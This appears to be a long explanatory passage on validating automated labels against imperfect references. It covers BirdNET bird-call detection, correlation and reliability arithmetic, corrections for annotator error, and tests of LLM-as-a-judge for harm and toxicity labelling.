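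*Flight of the bumble bee* compared buzzes recorded by microphones with visual counts of bumblebees and found a correlation of 0.97. However, the recordings averaged 417 buzzes an hour, nearly twice the 214 bees an hour that observers counted. The study suggests that one bee flying between plants produced several buzzes, and that observers missed bees foraging near scattered microphones. The buzz counts can therefore rank plots by activity, but they are not counts of bees. The study also compared automated buzz counts with manual ones and found a correlation of 0.96, but on only three plots, too few for statistical significance (P = 0.095).

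### What a correlation of 0.5 is worth

Correlations are easy to overrate. In the invented table of 1,000 replies, coding "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0 gives a correlation of 0.53 between the classifier's labels and people's, close to the kappa of 0.52. When the two measures are quantities, a correlation of 0.5 has three consequences.

If detection scores and field counts have a correlation of 0.5, a straight-line prediction from the scores explains 25% of the variance in the counts (0.5² = 0.25). The typical prediction error shrinks by only 13%, because it depends on the square root of the unexplained share, which is √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87. For example, if counts vary between sites with a standard deviation of 10 birds, guessing the average everywhere gives a typical error of 10 birds, while using the scores reduces it to 8.7.

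When the detection score and the field measurement both follow a normal distribution and have correlation r, the probability that the score puts two random sites in the right order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. When r is 0.5, this probability is two in three, compared with one in two for random guessing.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Reduction in prediction error | Random pairs in the right order |
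|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 86% |

Under the same assumption, about 32% of the sites in the top tenth by score are also in the top tenth by count. A conservation agency that can protect only a tenth of its sites would therefore find about three times as many of the top sites by using the score as by choosing at random, but about two thirds of the sites it chose would still be outside the top tenth by count.

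### A narrow range of sites

Correlation depends on how much bird numbers differ between sites, much as kappa depends on prevalence. Suppose each additional bird adds 10 detections on average, and weather, noise and the birds' habits scatter detections around the expected number with a standard deviation of 75. Across a region where bird counts have a standard deviation of 10, differences in bird numbers give the detections a standard deviation of 100. The total standard deviation is √(100² + 75²) = 125, and the correlation is 100/125 = 0.80.

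If a researcher visits only good habitat, where counts vary half as much, the correlation drops even though the detector works as before. Each bird still adds 10 detections and the scatter is still 75, but differences in bird numbers now contribute a standard deviation of only 50, so the correlation is 50 / √(50² + 75²) = 0.55.

A researcher can also raise the correlation between detection scores and field counts by adding some sites with no birds and a few crowded colonies, but the detector will be no better at separating two ordinary woods. Pooling species can have the same effect, since a common, noisy species tends to score high on both measures and a rare, quiet one low on both. A study that reports a correlation therefore needs to report the spread of the field counts too. The slope of the fitted line and the scatter around it are easier to compare between studies than the correlation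 is.

### Totals and single items

A detector with a correlation of 0.5 on single recordings can have a much higher correlation on totals across recordings. Its reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences. If the scores correlate with the true values at 0.5, reliability is 0.5² = 0.25, so the error variance is three times the real variance.

Adding up ten recordings from each site multiplies the real difference between sites by ten, and so its variance by 100. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only tenfold, from 3 to 30. The reliability of the total is 100 / 130 = 0.77. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of items, k:

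reliability of the total = k × reliability of one item / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability of one item)

The total's correlation with the true value is the square root of 0.77, or 0.88, up from 0.5 for a single recording.

This depends on the errors being independent. Suppose one of the three units of error is the same in every recording from a site, perhaps because a nearby stream masks the song. Over ten recordings, that shared unit grows to 100, as does the real difference, while the other two units together grow to 20. The reliability is then 100 / 220 = 0.45, and no number of recordings can raise it above 0.50. Likewise, if the invented safety classifier labelled a million replies with the same prevalence and error rates, it would flag about 142,000 where people would call 100,000 harmful, and the larger sample would only make the wrong total look more certain.

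Bird behaviour can create shared errors even if the detector is perfect. In *How to count bird calls?*, Hutschenreiter, Andresen and colleagues (2024) studied three species at 25 sites in Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. One was the collared forest-falcon, a solitary bird that defends better forest with longer bouts of calling. A good site may therefore produce more calls than a poor one from the same number of falcons, and recording for longer won't remove the difference. Hutschenreiter and colleagues propose counting the minutes that contain any call, which should depend less on how rapidly a bird repeats itself. The correlations between this count and two others from the same recordings were only moderate to high, so the choice of count can change which sites look richest.

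*Bioacoustics for species management* describes a detector for the song of the ʻamakihi, a Hawaiian forest bird, that was unreliable on individual songs but gave a plausible comparison of totals. Near Panaewa Zoo, it reported 68 songs. A manual check confirmed six of them, and an inspection of a tenth of the recordings found 22 songs the detector had missed. At Hakalau, it found 9,252 songs, with a higher rate at one study site than at the other, which matched the ranking from point counts. This is weak support because a worthless detector would have a one-in-two chance of ranking two sites correctly. The study attributes the extra errors at Panaewa to crickets that sang at the same pitch as the birds. Crickets at only one of the Hakalau sites could have distorted the comparison there, regardless of how many songs the detector counted.

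Funosas, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of BirdNET to infer European bird communities*, compared BirdNET with expert listening on 629 recordings from 194 sites and found moderate gains from judging whole recordings instead of single calls. On one-minute recordings, the best F1 score was 0.34 for individual vocalisations and 0.40 for whether a species appeared anywhere in the recording. The whole-recording score was 0.48 for five-minute recordings and 0.52 for ten-minute ones, though these were made in other places and labelled by other listeners. A longer recording gives BirdNET more chances to detect each species, but those chances are not independent if it has trouble with that species' song.

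### Automated detections against field surveys

Ecologists often use occupancy models to work out where a species lives. These models take a yes or no from each of several surveys of a site and estimate the probability that the species is present, allowing for surveys that missed it. One correct detection is enough for a yes, so the classifier can miss most of the calls in a survey without changing the result for that survey.

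Cole and colleagues (2022) compared occupancy models that used BirdNET detections with models that used manual annotations. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* (Schuster, Walston and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models gave similar results when BirdNET had long recordings to analyze, and that BirdNET's precision was above 0.70 for most of the 13 species. This is good evidence that moderate errors on single calls do not necessarily make a map of where species live inaccurate. But both models relied on sound recordings, so the comparison could not reveal birds that stayed silent or sang outside the microphone's range.

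False detections are a bigger problem for this use than missed calls, because one false report can make an empty site look occupied. Schuster and colleagues checked 60 detections for each of 20 species on farmland and grassland in Nebraska. At BirdNET's default threshold, all 60 detections were correct for both the common nighthawk and the eastern kingbird, but only seven were correct for the tree swallow. They also compared the number of species BirdNET found at ten sites with the number observers found in point counts. They judged BirdNET useful for estimating how many of the species use a site over a season, but warned that accurate abundance estimates for uncommon species may need traditional surveys as a check.

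The amount of recording strongly affects such comparisons. *BirdNET provides superior diversity estimates compared to observer-based surveys in long-term monitoring* used 97 ten-minute surveys for each method in Poland's Białowieża forest. BirdNET found 49 species in these surveys, while people analysing recordings found 61. BirdNET found 80 when it processed recordings of the whole day. The title's claim depends on comparing BirdNET's full-day results with people's results from ten-minute surveys.

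Two surveys can find the same number of species and still disagree about where each species is common. Lindner, Rösner and colleagues, in *Sampling effort for community composition higher by a magnitude compared to species*, tested this in 1.3 square kilometres of German forest. They trained their own neural network on 30 species and ran it on recordings from 14 locations a year, while expert observers surveyed the same forest six times each season. They compared the results using Procrustes analysis, which maps the locations separately for each survey method, placing those with similar bird communities close together, then rotates and rescales one map to fit the other. A perfect fit has a correlation of 1. The correlation cannot be negative, so even unrelated maps usually score above zero.

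The fit with the observers' relative abundances averaged 0.71 to 0.87, depending on the amount of recording. The fit with breeding territories, which the team mapped from the observers' sightings, was lower, at 0.64 to 0.73. The sightings and territories matched each other at 0.87 and 0.89 in the two years, but both came from the same fieldwork, so these figures do not show how well two independent surveys would agree.

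The number of detections per sighting also varied by species. Within 100 metres of the recorders, Lindner and colleagues had 14,317 chaffinch detections for 355 sightings (about 40 per sighting) and 4,365 robin detections for 301 sightings (about 15 per sighting). Using one conversion factor for both species would therefore make the ratio of chaffinches to robins nearly three times what observers found. Comparing the same species between locations avoids this problem if the factor is the same at each location. *A post-processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* partly addresses the differences between species by giving each its own threshold.

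Results for abundance are more mixed. Wilson, Heywood and colleagues (2025), in *The potential of acoustic monitoring to inform and expand common bird monitoring*, placed recorders on 28 one-kilometre squares in Scotland that volunteers already survey for the national Breeding Bird Survey. The correlation between BirdNET's call rates and the volunteers' counts varied with the species and the area counted. The willow warbler has a small territory and a song that carries about 100 metres, and its call rate correlated better with counts made near the recorder than with counts from the whole square. The reverse was true for the cuckoo, which people can hear more than a kilometre away. So a poor correlation can mean that the microphone and the observer sampled different areas.

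Detection rates can correlate weakly with abundance even when people, rather than a classifier, label the recordings. *Section 7 Abundance vs. acoustic detection rates*, an analysis posted online with its code, compares point counts with the rate at which people detected each species in ten-second clips. Abundance rose with the detection rate for 39 of 46 species, and the correlation was zero or negative for the other seven. Chance would produce a rise in about half the species, so 39 is strong evidence of a general link. But the detection rate couldn't be used to find the best sites for those seven species, even with a perfect classifier, because it would have reproduced the same rates.

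At colonies of Leach's storm-petrel, a seabird that nests in burrows, agreement with field counts depended on which feature of the recordings was measured. *Comparing imaging, acoustics, and radar to monitor Leach's storm-petrel colonies* compared several measures with the share of burrows in use. The rate of calls from flying birds after sunset explained 88% of the variance, and the rate of calls from the ground explained 64%. Acoustic energy, the overall loudness of the sound, explained 41%, and that link narrowly missed statistical significance. These percentages are adjusted downward for small samples. The published test statistic for acoustic energy implies eight observations and an unadjusted correlation of about 0.7, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.94, so the measure could be anything from useless to excellent. The rate of flight calls after sunset has a different drawback.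 In 2014 it exceeded 20 calls a minute and was close to saturation, the point beyond which more birds would add few calls that could be counted separately.

### Errors in the field counts

Human observers in the field also miss birds. In *The Use of Automated Bioacoustic Recorders to Replace Human Wildlife Surveys*, Zwart, Baker and colleagues (2014) compared recorders with human surveyors at detecting nightjars, which are active at night and hard to see. The recorders detected nightjars better, even when the researchers used only the recordings made during the human surveys. If the researchers had used the human surveys as the reference, they would have counted some of the recorders' correct detections as false alarms.

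More careful field methods do not fully solve this. *Counting the chorus* (2024) calls distance sampling, which estimates density from the distances to observed animals, the "gold standard" but notes its limitations for rare, cryptic and very abundant species. Differences in sampling time also matter. In Nebraska, observers spent 30 minutes at each site over three visits, while the recorders ran for four hours a day. A bird that spent one morning at a site could easily appear in the recordings and not in the point counts.

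In the Scottish squares, BirdNET reported 195 species, and the volunteers had recorded 60% of them over five years. The rest could be false detections or species the volunteers missed. Wilson and colleagues used a national bird atlas to remove species not expected in the area, and the volunteers had recorded 85% of those that remained. The increase suggests that many of the unmatched species were false detections. Some of the remaining 15% may have been real birds that the volunteers missed, but someone would have to listen to the clips to check.

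A researcher can measure how repeatable the field counts are without using any recordings. *Section 14 Abundance and detections repeatability analyses*, from the same online project as the comparison of 46 species, adds up the counts from each site's first, third and fifth visits and compares them with those from the second, fourth and sixth. If the two halves correlated at 0.5, the reliability of all six visits together would be 0.67 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A third of the variance in the field counts would then be error, which even a perfect detector could not predict.

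## When the human labels are themselves unreliable

If field counts have a reliability of 0.67, even a perfect detector would correlate with them at only √0.67, or 0.82. Errors in human labels limit kappa in the same way. The human ceiling is the highest agreement with human labels that a perfect classifier could reach. A kappa of 0.52 is hard to interpret without an estimate of that ceiling.

### How human error caps agreement

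Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are truly harmful, and each annotator has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. An annotator then marks 85 of the harmful replies and 27 of the 900 harmless ones. A perfect classifier flags only the 100 harmful replies, so it agrees with the annotator on 85 + 873 = 958 of the 1,000. The agreement expected by chance is 81.0%, so kappa is (0.958 − 0.810) / (1 − 0.810) = 0.78, which the Landis and Koch scale rates as "substantial", one level below its top category.

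Two such annotators agree with each other even less, because both make mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, both mark 0.85² × 100 = 72 of the harmful replies and 0.03² × 900 = 1 of the harmless ones as harmful. They agree on 92.2% of all replies, compared with the 80.1% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.61.

The lower figure is almost exactly the square of the higher one (0.78² = 0.61). To see why, code "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, and let d be a labeller's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, here 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82. When two labellers err independently, the covariance of their labels is

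covariance(A, B) = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × d of A × d of B

For the truth itself, d is 1. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations gives

correlation(A, B) = correlation(A, truth) × correlation(B, truth)

For two equally accurate annotators, the right-hand side is the square of one annotator's correlation with the truth. Kappa equals this correlation when both labellers flag the same share of items, and it is within 0.002 of it for the perfect classifier and the annotator above. A researcher who knows how well two annotators agree can therefore estimate how well a classifier would agree with the truth:

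agreement with the truth ≈ agreement with one annotator / √(agreement between two annotators)

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction for attenuation in 1904 for correlations between error-prone measurements. For the invented classifier, it gives 0.52 / √0.61 = 0.67.

A fuller calculation gives the same kappa and shows how many labels of each kind were wrong. If one such annotator produced the human column of the invented table, the 100 replies marked harmful would include about 73 that were truly harmful and 27 that were harmless, and the annotator would have missed another 13 harmful replies. If the classifier's errors are independent of the annotator's, the classifier's true results are as follows.

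| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 80 | 62 | 142 |
| Classifier does not flag | 5 | 853 | 858 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

Kappa against the truth is 0.67, but sensitivity changes far more, from 0.70 against the annotator's labels to 0.94 against the truth. About 26 of the 30 harmful replies that the classifier appeared to miss were harmless replies that the annotator had marked by mistake. When harm is rare, even a 3% false-alarm rate by the annotator means that many of the replies labeled harmful are harmless, and a good classifier appears to miss them.

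The correction is only as precise as the estimate of human agreement. If two annotators both label 200 replies and reach a kappa of 0.61, the 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.80. The corrected figure could then be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.80, before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.52.

The same arithmetic applies to the study of epistemic authority described earlier, in which a judge and a person reached a kappa of 0.52 and two people reached 0.54. If errors are independent, the ceiling is √0.54, or 0.73, and the judge's agreement with the truth is about 0.71. A judge that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other is therefore roughly as accurate as one of them, even though its agreement with a person, at 0.52, is well below the ceiling.

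### When the errors are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption, and a classifier trained on human labels is likely to violate it. Suppose annotators all tend to mark replies that contain an insult as harmful and pass those that are politely worded. As a result, they all mark the same 27 harmless replies and miss the same 15 harmful ones, and their kappa with each other is 1. A classifier trained on their labels can learn the same habit and agree with them perfectly. The correction then divides 1 by √1, which implies perfect agreement with the truth, when the real figure is 0.78.

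Shared errors can also bias the correction the other way. If the annotators have this habit but the classifier doesn't, the annotators agree perfectly even where their labels are wrong, so the correction leaves the classifier's kappa at 0.52 when it should rise to 0.67. A corrected value clearly above 1 shows that the assumption has failed, but shared errors can also produce plausible values, so a plausible value doesn't show that the assumption holds.

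### Why people disagree

The correction treats every disagreement as a random mistake, but only some are. A tired annotator may misread a sentence or press the wrong key, and would probably give a different label the next day. Other disagreements arise because the rule does not settle the case, for instance when nobody has decided whether a threat by a fictional character counts as harassment. People who understand the rule in the same way may also disagree because one finds a joke about religion demeaning and another does not.

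Researchers can find out whether annotators disagree because of slips, different readings of the rule, or differences of view. If annotators label the same items again a few weeks later, the labels that change are mostly slips. If they also note which part of the rule they applied, researchers can see where two people read it differently. Disagreements that persist after everyone accepts the same reading are probably differences of view.

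Adding annotators reduces the errors caused by slips. With three independent annotators like those described above, the majority vote has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.997, and the ceiling for a perfect classifier rises from 0.78 to 0.95. Adjudication, in which annotators discuss their disagreements or an expert decides, takes less work because it covers only the disputed items, but it misses errors that all the annotators made.

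When a rule is unclear, a vote only records which reading was more popular, so the rule itself needs to be made more precise. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) measured how much the wording of a rule matters by having one language model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. For hate speech, all the sources of labels, including people, differed on at most 20 conversations in 1,000. For non-violent crime, which can cover anything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, two definitions led to different labels on between 209 and 587 conversations in 1,000. Because the same model applied every definition, neither fatigue nor a difference in values can explain that gap.

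When people hold different views, a more precise labeling rule can make their labels agree only by adopting one of those views. That may be right for a company enforcing its own policy, but it hides information from a researcher who wants to know what the public finds offensive. If 40% of people consider a reply offensive, a large panel's majority vote will nearly always be "not offensive", just as it would be if only 2% did. Reporting the share of people who chose each label preserves this difference and lets a researcher compare a classifier's score with that share.

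### Labelling by very detailed definitions

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, use AI to help write definitions so detailed that people struggle to apply them, and then have language models do the labelling. They call each definition a constitution. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes required elements, a decision procedure, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. It defines separate labels for a user's harmful intent and for harmful content in the conversation.

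A person first points out a problem, such as a conversation that should not count as harassment because it is professional criticism. An AI system revises the document and checks it for contradictions. Models from different companies then use the document to label real conversations. Where they disagree, another AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the document and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. People therefore decide what a category should mean and leave the individual labels to the models.

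Berlin and Swanda gave three human annotators and three leading models the same constitutions and compared their labels on the 392 HarmBench conversations. When labeling intent for non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. The gap was small for harassment (4.3% against 3.8%). In the 91 cases where the human and model majorities differed, Berlin and Swanda found that people often chose a related category, such as financial harm, instead of deciding whether the conversation also met the definition of non-violent crime. People also marked threats and political criticism as harmful without checking the conditions in the constitution.

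Some of these human errors might disappear if annotators considered one category at a time. Berlin and Swanda argue that better training would probably reduce the second problem, but that retraining people after every revision would cost too much.

They also measured how often models disagreed on WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with another model, Opus 4.6, about harassing intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000. With the full constitution, that fell to 0.4, a 57-fold reduction, the largest in the study. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, improved less, from 40.4 to 5.9, mostly because it flagged harmful-sounding words without applying the exceptions.

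These rates can mislead in the same way as raw agreement. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to the constitution's explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target. Exclusions also reduce the number of conversations flagged, and two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two. Part of the 57-fold reduction may therefore come from the category becoming rarer. The sample contained as few as 16 conversations that counted as harassment under the constitution.

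A broader objection is that models can apply a rule consistently even when the rule is a poor measure of harm. A rule that defined every reply longer than 100 words as harmful would produce almost perfect agreement. A detailed constitution is far more sensible, but agreement among models that follow it shows only that the text is clear enough for them to apply it the same way. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that models of the same generation may share training biases that would not show up in their disagreements. Evidence that the labels are valid has to come from outside the panel of models. Patching the harassment constitution raised its F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65, so accuracy improved as well as consistency, but a score of 0.65 still leaves many errors.

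Even with the constitutions, three leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. More detail helps with such cases only if someone first decides how much suspicion is appropriate.

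### Estimating error rates without a reference

If several people have labelled the same items, a researcher can estimate each person's accuracy without knowing the right answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979, with medical records in mind. Their model assumes that every item has one true category, which nobody observes, and that each labeller has fixed error rates. It also assumes that among items with the same true category, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Statisticians call models with an unobserved category latent class models.

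The calculation starts from a guess at each item's true label, usually the majority vote. The researcher treats these guesses as correct and works out each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. The researcher then uses these rates to calculate the probability that each item is positive, giving more weight to the labels of accurate people. The rates are recalculated from these probabilities, and both steps are repeated until the numbers stop changing.

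For the annotators described above, the result would be close to a majority vote. A reply has a 93% probability of being harmful if two of the three annotators mark it as harmful, and 7% if only one does. The method improves more on a majority vote when annotators differ in skill, because one careful expert can then outweigh two careless volunteers.

With two categories, the model needs at least three labellers. Two labellers produce four combinations of labels, whose shares must add up to one, so the data supply only three independent numbers. But the model has to estimate the prevalence and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity, which makes five unknowns. Three labellers produce eight combinations and so seven independent numbers, exactly enough for the seven unknowns the model then has.

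The correction for attenuation is a simple case of the same reasoning. Suppose two annotators agree at 0.61 and a classifier agrees with each of them at 0.52. If all the errors are independent, the classifier's correlation with the truth is √(0.52 × 0.52 / 0.61), which is again 0.67.

The model finds the pattern that best explains why the labellers agree, which may not be the truth. If every annotator marks replies that contain insults, the unobserved category will be "contains an insult", and the method will give all of them very low error rates. With only three labellers, researchers can't detect the problem from the data, because estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven available numbers and leaves none to test the model. With more labellers, they can add terms for shared errors, but versions with different terms may fit the data about equally well and give different error rates. Adding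 language models to the panel does not help if they make the same errors.

In the Munich recordings, BirdNET correctly detected a song thrush that both experts at first missed. A latent class model would have treated the experts' agreement as evidence against BirdNET. Checking a small set of items against a better reference, such as a second careful listen or a record of what later happened to the user, can reveal shared errors that no analysis of the original labels would find.

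### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Many researchers only want to know whether a language model would label as well as the additional annotator they would otherwise hire. They can't tell this from the model's accuracy against the majority vote, because an individual person would not score 100% either.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the model with each annotator in turn. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items that they have labelled.

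1. The researcher sets one annotator aside. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
2. The researcher counts the items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and the items on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. A statistical test then checks whether the model's share of items is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowd workers.
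4. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance lets a model pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, and the size of the allowance can change the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as one annotator on 82, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 88. The annotator is ahead by 0.06. If the annotator is an expert, the allowance is 0.20, and the gap is far enough below it for the model to win (p = 0.006). For a crowd worker the allowance is only 0.10, so the gap is not significantly below it and the model loses.

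Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Their results show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the items in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot conversations, but beat none of the three experts. In a dataset about how pairs of words are related, it matched the majority on only 38% of items but passed. People agreed on only a third of the word pairs, so a model could match few of the labels and still do as well as a person.

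They also prove that, for category labels, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the annotators' majority vote. A model that gives the right answer when most annotators are wrong therefore scores worse than one that repeats their mistake. Passing the test shows only that the model is about as good as a typical annotator from that group, not that its labels are correct.

The procedure compares the model with particular people, so the same people have to label all the items. Crowd workers often label only a few items each, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that needs several labels for each item but no record of who gave them.

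1. The researcher draws a random sample of items from the dataset, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each item.
2. In a copy of this sample, the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
3. The researcher calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed ones, and notes the difference.
4. A margin allows the replacement to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed alpha can be up to 0.04 lower.
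5. The researcher repeats this several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed alpha stays within the margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels with known right answers. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues then applied it to 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every medium, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which told the model to reason step by step, 71 pairs (35%) passed. When they counted a pair as a pass if any of up to five prompting methods succeeded, the number rose to 95 (47%). The higher figure is somewhat generous, because an unsuitable model gets several chances to pass by luck.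 If it had five independent attempts with a 5% risk each time, its chance of passing at least once would be 23%, though attempts by the same model on the same items are not independent.

The dataset mattered more than the prompt. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, while none passed on four other datasets, including one about persuasion and one about hate speech. High agreement among people doesn't mean that a model can apply the same rule consistently. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one human label with a model's reduced alpha to between 0.18 and 0.61.

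One of the image datasets, CIFAR-10H, has an independent set of correct labels, and the average annotator is 94% accurate when checked against them. Omar and colleagues tested 45 combinations of a model and a prompting method on this dataset. The test passed eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, as they are on an easy task like labelling pictures of everyday objects. Where people are often wrong in the same way, a model that copies their mistakes will agree with them more. When Omar and colleagues simulated a bias shared by people and the model, fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed, but they still describe such a bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

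The test can become too lenient when human agreement is very low, because the margin widens as people disagree more. In the simulations, a model that labelled items at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above that. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

A model can also pass the test without reflecting a minority view. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different opinions, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. For studies where the differences matter, they suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group. They also offer a stricter version that fails a model if it makes the labels noticeably more uniform than people's.

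### When more than one label is reasonable

Both tests treat the label a person chose as that person's whole opinion. But someone reading a borderline reply may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible, and choose one only because the form allows a single answer. Researchers call this a forced choice, and it can make the wrong judge look best.

Suppose 1,000 replies include 100 that are clearly toxic, 800 that are clearly not, and 100 for which people consider both labels reasonable. When people must pick one label, they call the borderline replies "not toxic". Judge A treats those replies as clearly not toxic. Judge B treats both labels as reasonable, as people do, but outputs "toxic" when it must pick one. Both judges label the clear cases correctly. Judge A's kappa with people is 1, and judge B's is 0.62.

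Suppose a company wants to withhold every reply that could reasonably be called toxic. If people could tick more than one label, they would tick "toxic" for 200 replies. Judge B would tick it for the same 200, while judge A would tick it for only 100 and let all the borderline replies through. Judge B is therefore the right one for this filter, even though its kappa is lower.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied how often such reversals happen, using nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which included rating text for toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times when it had to choose one label and ten times when it could select every reasonable label.

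The human ratings came from existing datasets in which raters had to choose a single label, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the labels people would have selected if they could choose several. The simulation had one parameter, the probability that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the range they had measured in the models. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models, so models differ widely in how they handle borderline items.

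For each setting, Guerdan and colleagues picked the judge that scored highest on a given agreement measure, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing the full sets of acceptable labels. In an earlier version of the study, the best judge for filtering toxic comments ranked seventh of eight models under the forced-choice approach.

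The 31% is a maximum, and the rankings didn't always reverse. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge ranked best by Cohen's kappa and by error in estimated prevalence. The largest gaps appeared when people often accepted both labels, and the simulation assumed how often they do. Guerdan and colleagues also proved a more general result that doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem reasonable, forced choices are compatible with infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion, so collecting more of them cannot show which pattern is right.

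They prefer to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that is impossible, they recommend letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. Researchers who already have forced-choice data can collect both forced-choice and select-all ratings on a small subset and use them to estimate how people resolve borderline cases. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose automated judges almost as good as those chosen with complete data.

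### Two reviewers and ten AI incidents

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify news reports of harm involving AI. In a pilot check described in the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. MIT compared eight models with the consensus and used the reviewers' agreement before discussion as the human baseline.

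For ordered scales, MIT used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Several models matched or exceeded the human baseline on severity without any changes to their prompts. On the AI Act scale, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

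Agreement between two reviewers is not directly comparable with a model's agreement with their consensus, because both reviewers' ratings contain errors and a good consensus removes many of them. If the reviewers were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would agree with the truth at about √0.31, or 0.56, on severity. A model as accurate as one reviewer would then score 0.56 against an error-free consensus, so a model that scored 0.40 would beat the reviewers' baseline of 0.31 but still be less accurate than either of them. On the AI Act scale, where the baseline is 0.56, the equivalent target would be about 0.75. A consensus between two people still contains some errors, so the fair target on each scale is somewhere between the baseline and the target for an error-free consensus. MIT could avoid the problem by measuring each model's agreement with each reviewer's original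 ratings and comparing the average with the agreement between the reviewers.

The sample is also very small. On the AI Act scale, each incident received a single rating, so the baseline of 0.56 rests on ten pairs of labels. After the models did poorly on that scale at first, Opus 4.6 read their explanations and proposed five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five of the tracker's classification schemes. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to others. MIT plans a larger study and intends to hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the revised prompts.

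## How likely a single automated label is to be right

Anyone who acts on a single automated label needs to know how likely that label is to be right, and kappa doesn't measure this. The two earlier versions of the invented classifier both had a kappa of 0.52, but one version's flags were right 49% of the time and the other's were right 70% of the time.

### Bayes' rule for flags

The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that a reply is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a flag:

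odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. For the invented classifier it is 0.70 / 0.08 = 8.75, because the classifier flags 70% of harmful replies and 8% of harmless ones. At 10% prevalence, a flag raises the odds that a reply is harmful from 0.111 to 0.97, which is a probability of 0.97 / 1.97, or 49%. At 1% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 0.0101 to 0.088, which is a probability of only 8%.

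The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.30 / 0.92 = 0.33, so it reduces the odds that the item is positive to about a third of their previous value.

| Prevalence | Probability of harm if flagged | Probability of harm if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 10% | 49% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.03% |

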